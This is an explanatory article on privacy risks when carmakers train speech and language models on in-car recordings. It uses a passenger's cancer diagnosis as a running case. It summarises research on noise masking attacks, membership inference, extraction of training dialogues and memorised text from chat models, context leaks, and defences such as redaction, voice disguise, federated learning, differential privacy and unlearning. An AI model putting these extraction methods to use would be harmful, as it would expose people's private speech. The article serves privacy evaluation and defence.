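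Some of the correct names could be lucky guesses, but the recogniser got only 0.9% right on sentences it hadn't trained on, so it had probably memorised most of the names it got right. The researchers also had an advantage over a stranger, because they used the original recordings with only the name missing. When artificial voices read the same sentences, the success rate with silence fell to 1.6%. To try this on the clinic recording, an attacker would need a good idea of what the friend had said, which a colleague who suspected that she was ill might have.

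Keeping transcripts out of the first stage of training doesn't prevent noise masking attacks. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) took an encoder trained only on audio and turned it into a speech recogniser using other people's speech, which contained none of the names they were trying to recover. They recovered the correct name from 1% to 2% of the recordings they tested. When they discarded attempts that looked unreliable, about 8% of the remaining targets gave the correct name in the best case. A company's promise to train only on audio is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

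### Newer models that take audio

Recent studies of large audio models mostly test membership inference, the easier task of telling whether a recording was in the training data. They often report a score equal to the chance of ranking a randomly chosen training recording above one that wasn't used in training, so 50% is no better than guessing.

High scores for membership inference attacks can be misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a score of 93.8% on one popular speech dataset. But a simple classifier that did not use the model scored 99.8%, because the dataset's training and test recordings sounded different. On datasets without such differences, the attacks scored between 48.9% and 52.4%. Their failure on these datasets is good news for the people recorded, but the models may still have memorised some of the recordings.

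Dong and colleagues also replaced the original speaker with an artificial voice reading the same words. On recordings of European Parliament speeches, this cut the scores for two models from 62.0% and 68.1% to about 50%. They conclude that the models memorise the link between a voice and its words, so disguising the voice would help. That is plausible, but the clearest drop came from a dataset on which the simple sound classifier also scored 66.7%. Replacing the voice also removes differences in recording conditions, which could explain part of the result.

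The owner of a recording usually doesn't know what questions or labels a company attached to it. *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write 30 questions about a recording and answer them, and measures how certain the answers are. The researchers fine-tuned three audio models on 640 recordings and held back another 645 for comparison. Their method scored at most 60%. With the actual training questions and answers, the score rose to about 82% on the two models they tested this way.

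That gap matters for anyone trying to prove misuse. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unused recordings, the method caught about 10% of the training recordings on the two models where it worked best. If 100 of 10,000 recordings were in the training set, it would flag about 10 of those and 495 of the others, so only about 2% of the flagged recordings would be training recordings. The friend couldn't use such a result to show that a company had trained on her words. The company has its own labels and could run the much stronger test, so an auditor should ask for that test.

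### Getting conversations out of a language model

A car assistant that books tables or finds routes may learn from short structured summaries of what people want. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 8,438 conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants and hotels. They then prompted it to produce summaries and ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data.

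With no other information, up to 67% of the individual values extracted from the model, such as a name or a time, appeared in the training data, but at most 26% of the complete summaries did. Supplying part of a real summary raised the best results to 100% for values and over 70% for summaries. For the clinic trip, someone who knew the destination might try to extract the school and the noon deadline.

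These percentages exaggerate the danger to any one person. A value counted as extracted if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even if it revealed little about anybody, as with the name of a popular restaurant. The attack also requires the model's word probabilities, which a voice assistant doesn't normally give its users, so it is more realistic for a supplier's employee or a business customer with programming access than for a passenger speaking to the assistant.

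Zhang and colleagues assume that users' original sentences can't be extracted from the model, because it learns to produce summaries and never to reproduce its input. Szep and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They trained models on tasks where names appeared only in the input. Given the text before a name and the name's first letter, a small model produced the right name 25 times before training on the discharge summaries and 91 times afterwards. The leak was limited, since both totals covered only 15 different people, from more than 26,000 documents.

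General chatbots can also reproduce training text, even after developers have trained them to behave as assistants. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports extraction rates of up to 18.8% for word-for-word text from a Llama 3 chat model with 70 billion parameters. An older attack, which first fine-tuned the model, reached 2.8%. These rates don't measure how likely a chatbot is to repeat one driver's request, but they are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's refusal to disclose private data as proof that it holds none.

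Some leaks come from background text rather than training. An assistant may get a driver's contacts or earlier remarks to help it recognise names. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) tested two speech models on 679 word pairs and found that they sometimes replaced a spoken word with a similar-sounding one from the background text. For example, a model might write "Nexus", the name of a secret project, when the speaker said "Texas". Fine-tuning without background text produced almost no such leaks, but fine-tuning with it made them much more common. A carmaker can fix this fairly easily by giving the assistant only the background text it needs and deleting the rest.

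### Removing names before training

Removing sensitive words works well when engineers know what to look for. Amid and colleagues silenced every name that followed a title such as "mister" in the audio and removed it from the transcript. Correct extractions of names fell to zero, and the recogniser's word error rate on clear recordings rose only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Jagielski and colleagues got nearly the same protection by dropping recordings that contained such names, but removing frequently repeated phrases hardly helped.

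Names are harder to detect in conversations recorded in cars, because people rarely use titles such as "mister" with friends. Other sensitive details also need to be removed, and people disagree about which ones. In *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants marked what they would remove from written documents. They agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the items that must always be removed, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. The benchmark compares 35 models on 200 documents, and a model scores 1 if it redacts everything sensitive and nothing else. The best models averaged 0.71. Recorded speech would probably be harder to redact than written documents, because of transcription errors.

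A more general approach is to silence one random word in each training clip, which trains the recogniser to leave gaps rather than fill them in. When Amid and colleagues masked names with silence, this method, combined with added background noise, cut the share of names the recogniser filled in correctly from 11.8% to 0.3%. When they masked the names with other noises, the average fell only from 7.9% to 5.9%. The method barely reduces accuracy, so it is worth using, but it is a weak defence if the attacker can choose the noise.

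### Altering voices

Before training, software can make each recording sound like a different person. Some systems transcribe the speech and have an artificial voice read the transcript. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes others that reduce the speech to a limited set of sound units, which should discard much of what distinguishes the speaker. According to *Voice Agents* (2026), such units can still leak information about identity even when the transcript looks harmless.

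Researchers test voice-disguising systems by trying to match the disguised voices to known speakers. They usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the attacker is as likely to accept a wrong match as to reject a right one. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the best attackers reduced this rate by 25% to 44% compared with the standard test. The organisers concluded that earlier results had overestimated the protection, though the best systems still kept the error rate above 25%. A supplier that reports only the standard test may therefore be overstating how well it hides speakers' identities.

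Disguising a voice also leaves the speaker's words unchanged. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) replaced the voices in recorded phone calls and could still link calls by the same person from vocabulary and phrasing. Linking worked better the more a person said. When a language model rewrote the conversation, linking worked about as well as chance.

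Rewriting customers' recordings makes them much less useful for training speech recognition, because artificial speech can lose their hesitations and false starts. One of the rewriting models also cut the average utterance from about nine tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than six. Rewriting also aims to preserve meaning, so if the friend says that her biopsy found cancer, a good rewrite will still include the diagnosis.

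### Using artificial speech instead

A company can train a model without customers' recordings by writing scripts and generating the audio. This protects a person completely if neither the scripts nor the speech generator was based on recordings of them. If the company bases its scripts on real transcripts, the voice changes but the audio can still include private details, such as a diagnosis.

Artificial speech seems to work well for teaching a speech recogniser particular names. Züfle and Niehues fine-tuned their models on generated recordings of sentences containing a target word, and the models then recognised that word more accurately in real speech. A carmaker could probably teach its recogniser every clinic name in a country this way. However, Züfle and Niehues tested their models on read sentences, parliamentary speeches and conference talks, not on three people talking in a moving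 car.

### Keeping speech in the car

If the car answers a request itself and uploads nothing, the friend's words can't enter a shared model. But "on-device" describes only where the computing happens. Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that a local assistant can still keep summaries and inferred facts, send diagnostic data, or pass difficult requests to the cloud. A note in the driver's profile that he visits a cancer clinic would be sensitive even if the car had deleted the audio, and another person who uses the car might see it.

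With federated learning, which Google uses for some of its speech models, each car would train the model on its own recordings and send only the resulting changes, called gradients, to a server that combines them. But the car also needs correct transcripts to learn from, and nobody at the company can listen to the audio to write them.

*A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradients can also reveal identities, because the speaker of a training clip can be identified from a gradient alone. A partial solution is to split each car's contribution into random-looking shares for several servers, which can then compute the total without access to any individual contribution. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025) explains that such methods give exact results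 but require more computing and communication, and some need several parties online at once.

A finished model can still memorise training data even when the individual gradients are hidden. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) cites an attack that extracted other participants' personal information after federated training. A company that relies on federated learning should therefore test the finished model as carefully as one trained on a central server.

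### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one contribution can affect a trained model. In the usual method, engineers calculate the change that each training example would make, cap its size, and add random noise to the combined changes. A training procedure M satisfies the guarantee if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D') in S] + δ

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the training data, and D' is the same data with one protected unit removed or added.
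- M(D) is the model that training on D produces. It varies from run to run because training involves chance.
- S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would reveal the friend's diagnosis to a particular attacker.
- Pr is the probability that the trained model falls in that set.
- e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.
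- δ (delta) is a small extra probability that the formula allows on top.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every S. At ε = 1, the probability of a bad outcome with the friend's recording included is at most about 2.7 times the probability without it, plus δ. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981.

Suppose a model trained without her recording would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the diagnosis, perhaps by a lucky guess. Ignoring δ, training with her recording could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and about 0.3% at ε = 8. Szep and colleagues set δ to 0.00001, which adds another 10 in a million to the limit and so matters more than ε at ε = 1. If the starting chance were one in 1,000, the limit at ε = 8 would be above 100%, so there would be practically no guarantee.

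These are worst-case limits, and real leakage may be much lower. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) argues that guarantees weaker than standard differential privacy can be enough to limit the reconstruction of training data. Szep and colleagues used ε from 2 to 8. On the discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the best result of the four methods they compared. So ε = 8 can be useful, but a company that uses it should rely more on its test results than on the formula.

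A company's claim that it uses differential privacy conveys very little unless the company also gives ε, δ and the protected unit. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* reports recovering a social security number from GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, after training with the usual method for differential privacy. This one success is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which makes such a recovery less likely but doesn't rule it out.

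Differential privacy also reduces accuracy. Szep and colleagues found that training was unstable and that results varied a lot between runs. The cap on each example's influence probably also makes it harder to learn an accent that only a few drivers have, and learning such accents is one of the better reasons for using customers' speech. Adding noise in each car before any data leaves it is even harder. Yuca and colleagues cite research which found that vehicle data has so many dimensions that this approach adds too much noise.

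### One clip, one account or one speaker

The guarantee depends on what D' leaves out:

- If the unit is one clip, the formula compares training with and without that clip. A conversation that fills 20 clips gets a much weaker guarantee.
- If the unit is one account, it covers everything recorded under the driver's account, including what his friend said in his car.
- If the unit is one speaker, it covers everything that person said in any car.

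An account-level guarantee may not protect a passenger whose words are recorded under several accounts. Suppose the friend gets lifts to her appointments from five people, each with their own account, and talks about her illness every time. Removing one account leaves her words in the other four. Covering all five accounts multiplies ε by five, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for one account allows a factor of e⁵, or about 148, for all five, and δ grows as well. Amid and colleagues also warn that extending these guarantees to a group of examples can leave them weak.

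Speaker-level protection would suit her better, but the company would have to recognise her in all five cars, which would probably mean computing a voiceprint she never agreed to. Even then, the guarantee would cover only what she said herself. If two of the drivers also discussed her diagnosis with their families on the way home, a model could learn it from those conversations.

### Deleting a recording before and after training

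A company can fully prevent a model from memorising a recording by deleting it before assembling the training set. The company has to delete the audio, the transcript, any labels or summaries made from them, and any altered or artificial copies.

Deleting a recording after training only keeps it out of later versions of the model. The reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain from a version that never used it, but doing that for each request costs far too much. A more sensible approach is for the company to collect deletion requests and leave those recordings out of the next scheduled training run. Meanwhile, the old model stays in use, and cars that rarely update may run it for years. Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model, but one passenger's request is unlikely to lead to that.

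Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Szep and colleagues tested a method that trains a model further to give chosen words a lower probability. Unlearning reduced leaks more consistently than differential privacy and was easier to run. However, they tested the model on names other than the ones they had trained it to forget. The experiment therefore shows that the model became less likely to give out names in general, not that a company can erase one particular person on request.

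The method also requires a list of what the model should forget. To remove the friend's diagnosis, the company would have to find it in the recordings and keep it long enough to train the model to forget it.

Suppressed text may also come back. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public programming interface and got it to produce pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training. This wasn't a direct test of unlearning, because the articles hadn't gone through it, but it shows that a model can hold text it doesn't normally produce. A company that says it has removed someone's data should repeat its extraction tests after further fine-tuning, particularly if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

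### The clinic trip

Suppose that the friend says, "My biopsy found breast cancer, and the school doesn't know I'm leaving the choir." Anyone who works with her could recognise her from that, without her name or her voice. The safeguards would do the following:

| Safeguard | What happens to her diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Removing names | It stays, along with the choir and the school |
| Altering her voice | Every word stays |
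| Rewriting the transcript | The facts probably stay, in different words |
| Answering in the car and uploading nothing | It can't enter a shared model, though the car may keep a record |
| Federated learning | The recording stays in the car, but the model can still learn from it |
| Differential privacy | The model is less likely to reveal it, depending on ε, δ and the unit |
| Artificial speech from invented scripts | It never enters training |
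| Excluding trips with passengers | It never enters training if the exclusion works |

Protecting the passenger requires keeping her words out of the training set. Seat sensors can do much of this filtering without analysing what she said. Differential privacy is the most useful second defence for passengers the filter misses, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising which sentences are sensitive. Removing names and altering voices are still worth doing for drivers who have opted in, since most of their requests contain nothing as distinctive as what she said.

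A company can test the combination by planting invented stories of this kind in the training data, some in a single clip and some spread over several accounts. After training, it can compare how readily the model completes those stories with how readily it completes similar ones left out of the data. The planted speakers should include passengers, because a test that uses only account holders would miss the problem.

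### When nothing leaks

Even a model that reveals nothing may have been trained on recordings the company had no right to use. *Voice Agents* describes consent as having to cover capture, retention, reuse and deletion. A test that fails to extract recordings from the model doesn't show that people consented to any of these.

Low leakage is a safeguard, and under European and Californian law it can help a company justify a use that drivers might reasonably expect. The argument that training does no harm if nobody can learn from the model what was said therefore has some force for the driver's own request. It is weaker for the friend, because she has never dealt with the company that holds her words. Differential privacy applies only after the company has taken the recording from the car, stored it and perhaps had somebody transcribe it.
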